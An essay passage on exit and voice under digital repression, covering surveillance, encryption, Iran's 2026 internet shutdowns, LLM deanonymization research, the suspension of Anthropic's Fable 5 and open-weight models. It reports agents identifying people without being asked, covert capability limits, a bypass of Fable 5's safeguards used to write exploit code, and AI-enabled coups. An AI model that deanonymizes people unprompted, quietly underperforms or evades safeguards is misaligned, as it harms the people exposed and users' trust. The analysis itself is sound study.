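Freedom House recorded 126 incidents in 2025, down from the 160 that its *NEW DATA* reported for 2024. But the number of governments responsible rose from 23 to 30, according to its *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025*. China, Vietnam and Russia were the most active. These numbers can still change. The new total is about 30 higher than the previous edition's 1,219 incidents plus the 126 from 2025, so Freedom House must have added older cases. The count leaves out online threats and spying, which are probably far more common than kidnappings.

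Detentions and unlawful deportations made up 97 of the 126 incidents. These usually require help from the country where the exile lives, because foreign police cannot normally arrest people there. Some governments help for economic or diplomatic reasons. In November 2024 the Ugandan opposition leader Kizza Besigye disappeared while visiting Nairobi for a book launch. Kenya denied involvement, then admitted six months later that it had helped Ugandan agents. Its officials cited trade between the two countries. Besigye is now on trial for treason in Uganda.

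Governments can also get help from police who do not realise that a case is political. A government can ask Interpol, which shares information among the police forces of 196 countries, for a Red Notice, an alert asking other countries to find and arrest a wanted person. Interpol generally assumes that its members' requests are reasonable. A team of 45 people reviews more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, about one per person per working day, as well as other alerts. Even after Interpol introduced extra checks on Russia, it approved 90 per cent of Russian requests, according to leaked documents that Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan cite. About half of the people who asked Interpol to delete such notices succeeded. The share of all Russian notices that were political may be lower, since the people with the strongest cases may be the most likely to complain.

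Freedom House linked only 11 of the 2025 incidents to Interpol, but lawyers at GYH (2026) call this a tiny share of the abuse. In 2024 Interpol's appeals body found 322 cases in which the data broke the rules or the government concerned refused to cooperate with its checks. Exiles can remain at risk even after winning their case. Croatia detained the Turkmen activist Aya Niyazova on a Red Notice in 2022, and Polish border guards detained her on the same notice three years later. Interpol cancelled it in 2026.

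Threats to relatives require no help from another country. Officials identify an exile's parents or siblings and threaten to make them suffer unless she stops speaking out. Schenkkan calls this "coercion-by-proxy" and says governments now usually deliver such threats digitally. Some governments also extend travel bans to critics' relatives, according to Zawahir and colleagues. An exile can protect herself by moving house, but that doesn't protect relatives still under the government's control.

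Digital surveillance helps a government find its targets and choose how to threaten them. Spyware, which secretly takes over a phone, can reveal the owner's messages, location and contacts, including people who never left the home country. Schenkkan reports that such technology has become cheaper and easier to use, which allows more governments to pursue people abroad. Some pursuers still use force to try to get into a phone. In January 2025, armed men in Nairobi briefly abducted Maria Sarungi Tsehai, a critic of Tanzania's president who had fled to Kenya, and tried to unlock her phone.

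## Can private digital spaces serve as a refuge?

People who cannot leave a country may still be able to send messages that its government cannot read. WhatsApp alone encrypts the messages of more than two billion people, most of whom are not hiding from anyone, and joining them takes a phone and a few minutes. But encryption protects only what people write and read, and the police can still arrest them.

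### What each tool hides

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company that carries the message cannot read it, but it can usually still see who wrote to whom and when, and a government may be able to obtain those records. They could show police everyone who messaged a strike leader the night before a strike, which may be all the police want to know.

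An anonymity network hides who is visiting a site. Tor, the best known, passes traffic through three computers that volunteers run. The operator of the first can see the user's internet address but not the site, and the operator of the last can see the site but not her address. Her internet provider can often tell that she is using Tor, which may be enough to attract attention. A virtual private network (VPN) is simpler and usually faster, because it sends traffic through one company's server, often abroad. The user has to trust that company, because it can see both who she is and which sites she visits.

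A satellite internet dish exchanges signals directly with a satellite, so domestic internet companies cannot see the traffic or cut it off. But the dish needs a clear view of the sky and gives off a radio signal that police nearby can detect. The satellite company also knows roughly where each dish is and can switch it off. Users of Starlink, the largest such service, therefore depend on SpaceX, an American company, instead of a domestic provider.

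### How governments close these spaces

A government that cannot read messages can still block them. In many countries, international internet traffic passes through a few companies, and a government that controls them can cut everyone off with an order. But a full shutdown also stops card payments, deliveries and some of the government's own work.

It can avoid much of that damage by blocking everything except an approved list of sites and apps. Ordinary censors have to find each forbidden site, and its owners can open a new one the same day. Under an approved list, a new site or VPN server is unreachable from the start because nobody has approved it. Russia published such a list in September 2025 for use when it shuts down mobile internet. Freedom House found that Russia has also tightened its control over the internet providers that enforce such blocks (quoted in Hendrix and Jahangir,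 2026, *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*).

Identity checks attach a name to an account without changing its encryption. A government can require people to identify themselves when they buy a SIM card, open an account or prove their age. Bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026) reports a new age-verification rule in Türkiye. A site that has to keep children out must check adults as well. Some systems can confirm a visitor's age without passing on her name, but if anyone stores the name, the police can later ask for it. Democracies are adopting some of these measures too, and Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) describes new barriers from governments "across the ideological spectrum".

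Scanning gets around encryption by examining a message on the phone, before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage against a database of known child abuse images. It dropped the plan the next year after privacy researchers objected. Such a scanner finds only copies of pictures in the database, but whoever controls the database could add a protest leaflet. A language model on the phone could search messages for a topic instead, such as plans for a strike, without anyone supplying the exact words.

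Governments can also order companies to weaken the protection they give users. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its optional end-to-end encryption for cloud storage, after newspapers reported that the British government had secretly demanded access. Such an order is less useful against free software that no company controls, though a government can still make app stores remove the software.

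The police need none of this if they can get into the phone itself. The armed men who abducted Maria Sarungi Tsehai in Nairobi tried to get into hers. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) covers the copying of data from the phones of activists, journalists and migrants, and the use of spyware in countries including Egypt, Mexico, Poland and Sudan.

### Iran's shutdowns in 2026

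Iran's government cut off the internet on 8 January 2026, as protests spread across the country. The near-total shutdown lasted 20 days, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026*. After the United States and Israel launched strikes in late February, the government cut the country off again for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown Freedom House has recorded.

The second shutdown ran from 28 February to 26 May, according to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026), a review of Iranian posts about the internet. The government could impose the shutdown by giving orders to a few companies, because it controls the gateways through which international traffic enters Iran.

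Starlink traffic bypasses those gateways. In January it was one of the few ways to get online, despite reports of heavy interference, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). The share of Iranians it kept connected is uncertain because Starlink is illegal in Iran, which gives owners good reason to hide their dishes. Even if the country had 100,000 terminals and ten people shared each one, they would have served only about a million people, roughly 1 per cent of the population.

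Iran claimed in October that it had neutralised Starlink during the January protests, according to Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026). Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads its national cyberspace centre, called the operation completely successful. But a few days earlier, a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, had warned that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead.

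If Iran could reliably disable every terminal, it would not need to consider a power cut. Perhaps its jamming works only in some places or against a few terminals. Both officials also had a reason to exaggerate, since either statement might discourage people from buying a terminal. Digital Impact Lab points out that a power cut would stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, while terminals with batteries or generators might stay online.

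The shutdown did not affect everyone equally. Iranians complained about "white SIM cards", their name for phone lines that the state exempts from filtering, and by May providers were selling packages called "Internet Pro". Exemptions make a long shutdown easier for a government to sustain, because it can keep the institutions it needs online while cutting off everyone else.

Others paid high prices for VPNs. One user recalled switching a VPN on for a minute at a time to save data and sometimes going four or five days without internet to afford the next VPN. Paying by bank card also reveals who bought the VPN.

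The May reopening was only partial. In June, users reported slower connections and great difficulty reaching Instagram and TikTok even through VPNs, according to *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026). Radio Farda reported that a government spokesperson later admitted that officials were deliberately slowing the internet, citing war conditions and the threat of cyberattacks.

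### Naming anonymous writers

Many people who write under a false name rely on nobody taking the trouble to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much trouble this now takes. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. Language models turned each person's posts into a profile and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It correctly named 226 of the 338 (67 per cent), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

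These users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their real names have little reason to hide other details of their lives. In a more realistic test, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work, and apparently got nine right. The researchers had to judge those matches by hand, so that number is uncertain.

Lermen and colleagues also started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Software picked out the 100 most similar accounts for each profile, one language model chose the most likely match, and a stronger one checked the choice. When the researchers set the threshold for a match high enough that 99 per cent of the answers were right, the system still found 45 per cent of the people. An older statistical method found 0.1 per cent.

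In a newer experiment, described in *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without a web search or a list of candidates. They used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time. It also gave the username behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, and 69 per cent of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year.

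Success at identifying writers depended heavily on how much of their writing the model had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, but 76 per cent of those it rated as most familiar. It also did better with longer texts, identifying who wrote 14 per cent of stories under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000.

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that when she tested Claude Opus 4.7, it identified her as the author of unpublished writing, including some from high school. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that snippets of 150 words were enough, but that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names.

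A well-known academic who criticises the government anonymously is therefore at much greater risk than a factory worker who has never posted anything. The worker's protection may not last. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many of the Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, a model released less than two months earlier.

AI agents can also identify people from records that contain no writing. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sparse data from an old set of Netflix film ratings. The agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method. In another test, agents linked records to individuals even when nobody had asked them to.

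A government could use such methods on a large scale even if they sometimes failed. Investigating 100,000 accounts at $4 each would cost $400,000. If the Hacker News success rate held, which is unlikely for people who are trying to hide, the government would get about 67,000 correct names and 7,400 wrong ones. A careful court would want more evidence, but police who only wanted a list of people to question might accept the errors.

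Writers can use AI to disguise their style, but this helps only partly. When Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite the Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying who wrote them fell from 16.8 to 10.4 per cent. On a smaller set of private reviews, it fell from about 41 to 15 per cent. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a more effective method, in which an AI agent tries to identify the author, then uses what it learned to guide the rewriting. Deleting old posts does not remove them from existing models. Models also rarely refuse to identify writers, and those that refused most often did so for under 2 per cent of texts.

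A model that recognises a writer can sometimes also imitate her. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of several hundred Reddit users. For 45 per cent of the users it knew well and had already identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real person. A government could use such imitations to frame a critic, although a critic could also claim that something she really wrote was an imitation.

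### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that, as far as is publicly known, nobody can solve quickly enough to read the messages. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST, the American standards agency.

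Those newer standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, rely on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years but now intend to do so in the first half of 2027. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

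The delay still matters to dissidents, because a government may be recording encrypted messages that it cannot yet read. If it later discovers the same weaknesses, it might be able to read them even after everyone has switched to the new standards. Some messaging apps began adding post-quantum protection early, including Signal in 2023 and Apple's iMessage in 2024, so their recent messages probably do not depend on older methods alone.

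The reassurance covers only these weaknesses, and researchers may find others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use at the time. Researchers look for such flaws so that people can replace a weak method before an attacker exploits it.

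### Why encryption still protects people

Encryption becomes more valuable when AI can read messages for the police. A language model could read every unencrypted message in a country and pick out the ones about a strike, so people can no longer rely on the police not having time to read them all. To read encrypted messages, the police still have to get into the phones, install scanners or break the encryption.

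Suppose a government can use software to read one person's unencrypted messages for a cent a day, but has to spend $1,000 breaking into their phone if the messages are encrypted. Reading a million people's unencrypted messages would cost $10,000 a day, while breaking into all their phones would cost $1 billion. The government could still afford to target a few hundred dissidents, but it could not search the whole population for people it did not already suspect.

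Encryption is also cheap and easy to spread. The methods are public, an ordinary phone can run them, and a programmer in one country can write an app for people in another. Because billions of people already use encrypted apps, using one does not in itself mark anyone as a dissident. Tor and satellite dishes have far fewer users, so using them may attract more attention.

AI also helps people defend their devices. Spyware usually gets in through flaws in a phone's software, and AI can help the manufacturer find those flaws first and fix them. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), an open letter from August 2026 argued that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses, though its signatories also expected more frequent and complicated attacks. But an exile with an old phone may not receive any fixes.

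### Can private conversation restrain a ruler?

A woman who moves her conversations to an encrypted app still goes to work, pays her taxes and lives at the same address. The ruler loses information about her, but no income. In the first section's example, surveillance raised her cost of leaving to 60, which let him take 80 of the 100 she produced. He can still take 80 if the app only lets her complain in private.

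Private messages restrain the ruler more if they help a citizen leave. Suppose she can use them to find a reliable smuggler and arrange her journey unnoticed, cutting her risk of capture from 50% to 20%. Capture would cost her 100, so her cost of leaving falls from 60 to 30. The ruler can then take only 50 from her before she would be better off abroad.

Encryption can help hide who has a job offer abroad or is quietly angry, which makes it riskier for a ruler to single people out. But the ruler can still learn a good deal from bank records, cameras and phone locations.

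The larger benefit of private digital spaces is probably to voice, because people can compare grievances, plan a strike or send news abroad with less risk than if the police could read their messages. But plans that remain private put no pressure on a ruler. East Germans had to fill the streets in 1989, where anyone could see them, and today cameras could also identify people in the crowd. A government can also cut the connection just when organisers need it, as Iran did in January.

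A company is more vulnerable to digital exit than a ruler is. If people leave its platform for a rival's encrypted app, it loses the advertising revenue they brought in, and it has no police force to make them return.

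## Can users and countries leave the AI systems they depend on?

Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. The US government had ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers then needed another system that could do the same job, just as they would have if they had chosen to leave.

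### The June suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department issued the order under its power to control exports for national security. The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials may have feared that a group linked to China would use the same method, but that explanation rests on anonymous sources, as The Next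 Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process. It warned that the directive's standard would stop almost every new release by the leading AI companies.

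Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its contract with the Pentagon. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by publicly warning how dangerous Mythos was.

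On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to look for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised officials early access to its most capable new models.

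Fable 5 came back with a new filter that users had no part in negotiating. The filter blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Most users who lost Fable 5 probably coped well enough while it was unavailable. Anthropic's older models still worked, as did its competitors'. The Next Web reports that paying customers went elsewhere, but gives no figures. A British MP complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost the model, though none of them could have relied on it for more than three days. Blockchain Commons, which promotes technology that users control themselves, called the immediate disruption minor. Users would find it much harder to lose a model they had used daily for a year.

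A future order could also be easier to impose. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If they do check, the government could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, who are best placed to get the order lifted.

### What keeps a customer from leaving

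A company that has used one model for a year has usually built a lot around it. The provider may hold the company's files and past conversations. The company's programmers have written instructions that suit that model's quirks and connected it to the company's databases, and they would have to test all of this again with a different model. The staff have learned which tasks they can trust it with. The alternative may also be worse at the work.

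The law professor Mikołaj Barczentewicz tried GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, for programming. In *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, he expects it could do most of what he uses American models for, if he guided and checked it more. But he warns that using a weaker model can cost more than its low price suggests, because adapting it takes time and expensive expertise.

Suppose a firm pays $30,000 a month for a model whose work is worth $100,000 a month to it. A rival charges the same for work worth $90,000, and moving would cost $120,000, or $10,000 a month spread over a year. The current provider can raise its price by up to $20,000 a month before the firm would do better to leave. Half of that comes from the better model and half from the cost of moving. Rules that let customers take their data with them reduce only the second half.

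A provider can also make its service worse without changing the price. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew covert limits on what Fable 5 could do after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Complaining worked only because somebody noticed the limits, and customers are unlikely to leave over a change they cannot see.

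The ability to leave seems to have helped some of the same customers a few weeks later. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but in July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison says he thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from the Chinese model Kimi K3, had made the original plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. Subscribers to the cheaper plans got a one-time $100 credit and still had to pay for Fable 5 by use.

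Those customers could pressure Anthropic because it would lose their fees if they left. Foreign users had much less leverage over the US government, which had ordered the June suspension and would not directly lose that revenue.

### Europe's alarm

*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes strong reactions from European politicians, including the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The European Union gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside. The United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

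Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published a note called *Dependence Day?* (2026), which argues that a foreign "kill switch" is no longer hypothetical. The council also feared that AI was turning from a mass-market product into a scarce resource controlled by a few companies, and that talk of existential risk was helping to justify this. It wanted Europe to create a larger market for its own AI companies, build computing power that American firms would not monopolise, attract engineers from abroad and develop its own frontier models.

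The European Commission had proposed some of this on 3 June, nine days before the order. It aimed to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, as part of a package that would need an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade. The Commission had not decided where the money would come from. Only about 10 per cent of the cloud contracts covered by the proposal would have to meet a strong standard of European control, and the economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

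European companies were less eager to switch. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that most choose AI mainly for performance and value for money. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". A firm that buys a weaker European model bears the disadvantage itself, while a stronger European industry benefits everyone, including competitors who kept buying American models.

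Some large firms, such as Siemens and Renault, instead spread their risk by using American, European and Chinese models. That protects them better than buying one American model through several cloud companies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as places to buy the current version, but all three are also American and have to obey American orders.

Experts disagree about what Europe should do. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models, since the last few percentage points of performance may not justify the cost of a race. Barczentewicz thinks Europe needs to keep access to the best models, especially for defence and cybersecurity. He proposes building so many data centres in Europe that American companies come to rely on them, so that a cutoff would hurt the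 United States too. But a US order to cut off European users would not by itself stop those data centres from serving Americans. To deter a cutoff, Europe might have to make a credible threat to restrict them.

He also points out that the Commission's plan to speed up building permits does not give data centres a right to an electricity connection. A project could get its permit within a year and then wait several more years for power.

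Even if Europe succeeded, its citizens would not necessarily gain an exit. A French hospital would be safer from a decision made in Washington, but the French government could more easily switch off the hospital's AI. A French protester might well prefer a provider in a country where her government has less influence.

### Models that nobody can switch off

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy and run it. If a hospital runs a copy on its own computers, that copy keeps working even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms, or has to stop providing the model because of a government order.

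Running that copy takes a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer has. Smaller models need less but are not as good. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best open model scores three points below the top model on a widely used index, while the best model that fits on one server scores about ten points below and the best that fits on one graphics chip about 23.

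Developers in Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 people cited practical problems more often than poor performance as an obstacle to using open models. Twenty-seven per cent named the cost of computing, 24 per cent maintenance and 23 per cent the difficulty of setting the models up. Seventeen per cent said the models were not good enough.

A country that can't make its own chips would therefore still depend on others. But the chips it has already installed would keep working after an export ban, whereas a provider can cut off access to an online model the same day.

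Users who cannot afford the hardware can rent an open model from a company that runs it for them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day by August. Renting means relying on a provider again, but several companies can offer the same model, so a customer can switch providers without changing the instructions and tests built around the model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices in August, its customers could look for another company running the same model.

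### How far behind are they?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

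The gap between open and closed models grows whenever no new open model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot published its model's weights on 4 November, and 93 days by 3 December. If developers stopped publishing weights now and closed models kept improving, the gap would reach 458 days in a year. Open models remain a useful fallback only if someone keeps releasing new ones.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on a related index and found that the gap would vanish on that date. Dborin did not take this very seriously, because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months for two years. The average turned out to be the better guide. Mozilla estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. All these figures compare models that the public can use, so open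 models are probably further behind the models that companies keep to themselves.

Being a few months behind the best models matters little to an office that uses AI to summarise letters. On a test of professional work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, that means graders would still prefer Kimi's work about 37 times in 100. The gap matters much more in a contest, such as when a bank's security team faces attackers with a better model. Most businesses would therefore lose fairly little by leaving the best closed models, but a defence ministry could lose a great deal.

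### Dependence on China

Most of the leading open models are Chinese. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI companies, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's figures exclude requests that customers send directly to a provider, so they probably understate the use of American models.

A European company that replaces an American model with a downloaded Chinese one is safe from a sudden cutoff by either country. China's government could still order its companies to stop publishing new models, and it already limits where their researchers may travel. The United States could make it illegal to use Chinese models or to publish American ones. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban this summer and decided against it.

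Users also inherit whatever the developer trained into a model, such as a political slant or a hidden security flaw. They can retrain the model to some extent, but they cannot easily find out how it acquired these traits. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with enough information about the training data to meet the standard definition of open source.

### Weights that nobody can recall

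The developer cannot take an open model back from criminals either. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter and applied it to every user of Fable 5 within three weeks. If the model's weights had been public, Anthropic could still have released a safer version, but attackers could have kept the old one and retrained it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The company also could not have watched what they did with it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks. Anyone who runs their own copy of an open model, including dissidents and thieves, escapes that monitoring.

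Open models are further behind at hacking than at most things. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. That gives defenders some time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can find the same ones. Defenders may not need much more time than that to secure a single program, but they have to secure every system they run, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. Organisations using Mythos 5 lost at least two weeks of this head start because of the June order.

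Supporters of open weights can reply that keeping models closed does not keep dangerous abilities from attackers for long. Anthropic itself suspects that no provider can make a model's safeguards perfect, and an open Chinese model could write the same exploit code that got Fable 5 suspended. This is a good argument for allowing open models whose abilities criminals can already get elsewhere, but it doesn't justify publishing a much more capable one.

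The French council argues that restricting open models would make it harder for outsiders to audit AI and to build tools that protect children online. A company can let auditors examine a closed model, but it chooses the auditors and decides what they may see.

A head start also helps less against some dangers than others. Engineers can fix a software flaw within a day of finding it, though installing the fix everywhere takes longer. No one can protect people from a new disease that quickly, so publishing a model that could help someone make one would be much harder to justify. But most users don't need the newest model as a fallback. Developers could withhold a powerful model's weights until they had tested it thoroughly and defenders had had time to prepare, and still leave the public with a useful alternative.

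### Does the ability to leave make power legitimate?

If people could immediately switch to an equally good AI provider, those who stayed with their current one would seem to have accepted its rules. Blockchain Commons writes that "without the ability to walk away, consent collapses into coercion" and urges people to own their models and hardware. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that being able to walk away is not enough.

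In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) examines the computer systems through which people now deal with one another, such as social media, search engines and chatbots. The companies that run these systems set and enforce rules for millions of people, so Lazar asks what gives the companies the right to govern. He denies that users' freedom to leave gives them that right.

Other people's choices can make a refusal pointless. If enough people share their data, a company can learn to predict the behaviour of those who refuse. Someone who then agrees to share her data may only want the small benefit on offer, since she will bear the harm either way, so her agreement does not show that she accepts the company's power.

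Staying with a company also means little unless the alternative is acceptable. A choice between two awful companies gives neither the right to govern. If one improved, the other's users could move somewhere decent, but it would be strange for the company that hadn't improved to gain authority because of its competitor's good behaviour.

Lazar's deepest objection is that a company still makes all the rules when its users can only accept them or leave. The users are not the company's equals, and they do not collectively shape their common life. He thinks people must be able to challenge and resist the rules from within, which is closer to what Hirschman calls voice than to exit. He also warns that easy exit can hinder good government, because rules are hard to enforce on people who can leave.

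Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, starts from a different idea of freedom, in which a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, Fable 5's users were already at somebody else's mercy before 12 June, even though they hadn't felt it yet.

Hamilton argues that people can't fully escape the platforms' influence by deleting their accounts. Someone who opts out altogether can lose her job, since so much work depends on email and online documents. Even if she manages to leave, the people who remain on the platforms will still vote, and she will have to live under the politicians they elect and the laws those politicians pass, whatever influenced their votes.

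These arguments defeat the claim that exit makes power legitimate, but exit can still restrain a company. Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions because it apparently feared losing customers, whether or not it had any right to set their terms. Hamilton's point about people who leave is a problem even for this more modest claim. A provider has a reason to please its customers, but those customers may be employers, banks or government offices, and a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI has no subscription to cancel.

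## Does exit restrain a ruler or company that no longer needs people?

A threat to leave works only on someone who would lose by it. In the first section's example, a subject produced 100 and could get 70 by moving abroad, so the ruler could take no more than 30. Suppose AI and robots now do most of her old work, and what she still does is worth only 5. Suppose also that the ruler spends 10 a year on her share of the roads, clinics and police, a cost the earlier example ignored. Even if he takes everything she produces, he loses 5 a year while she stays, and he saves that 5 if she leaves.

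A ruler would stop minding a worker's departure long before her work became nearly worthless. Suppose she can get 70 abroad and he spends 10 on her at home. To keep her, he has to leave her at least 70, so once she produces less than 80, the most he can take no longer covers what he spends. In Clark and colleagues' game, her continued support then has negative value to the government, so it has no reason to give way to her, however good her life abroad would be.

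Her prospects abroad would probably shrink too. Moving would have got her 70, largely because she could work there. If the other country has the same machines, her work is worth only 5 there as well, and its government would also have to spend 10 on her. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to reduce people's chances to immigrate, because countries admit immigrants mainly for the economic benefits of their work.

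A ruler who no longer needs people might well open his borders. East Germany built its wall to keep workers in, but a government with no use for workers would save money by letting them leave. Other governments have used emigration to ease pressure at home. But an open border would do nothing for those who stayed, and many who wanted to leave might find no country to take them.

### Why AI might make people dispensable

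Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over governments and companies without anyone intending it. People influence these institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed as workers, taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed matters more than voting, though it is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed its people. If one company replaces its staff with cheaper AI, its rivals have to follow or lose business. A government that keeps human officials and soldiers may likewise fear falling behind other states.

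Silicon Valley companies have given their engineers free meals and done their laundry to keep them from leaving for a competitor. Drago and Laine use this to illustrate that powerful organisations look after people who bring in money or who could remove them from power. A government that taxes its people's earnings benefits from good schools, because educated workers earn more. If AI earns the money instead, the schools cost the same but bring in less. Drago and Laine accept that parents may always prefer human teachers, but reply that the government would have lost its economic reason to fund the school.

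Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups is about leaders who would deliberately replace people with AI. A president could swap civil servants for AI systems that obey only him. After a coup, he could replace even the allies who helped him seize power. Strikes would also be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' work.

AI will not necessarily end a ruler's need for taxpayers, soldiers, officials and skilled staff all at once. For example, a ruler might fund the government by taxing AI companies but still need human soldiers to guard their data centres.

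### Governments that live on oil

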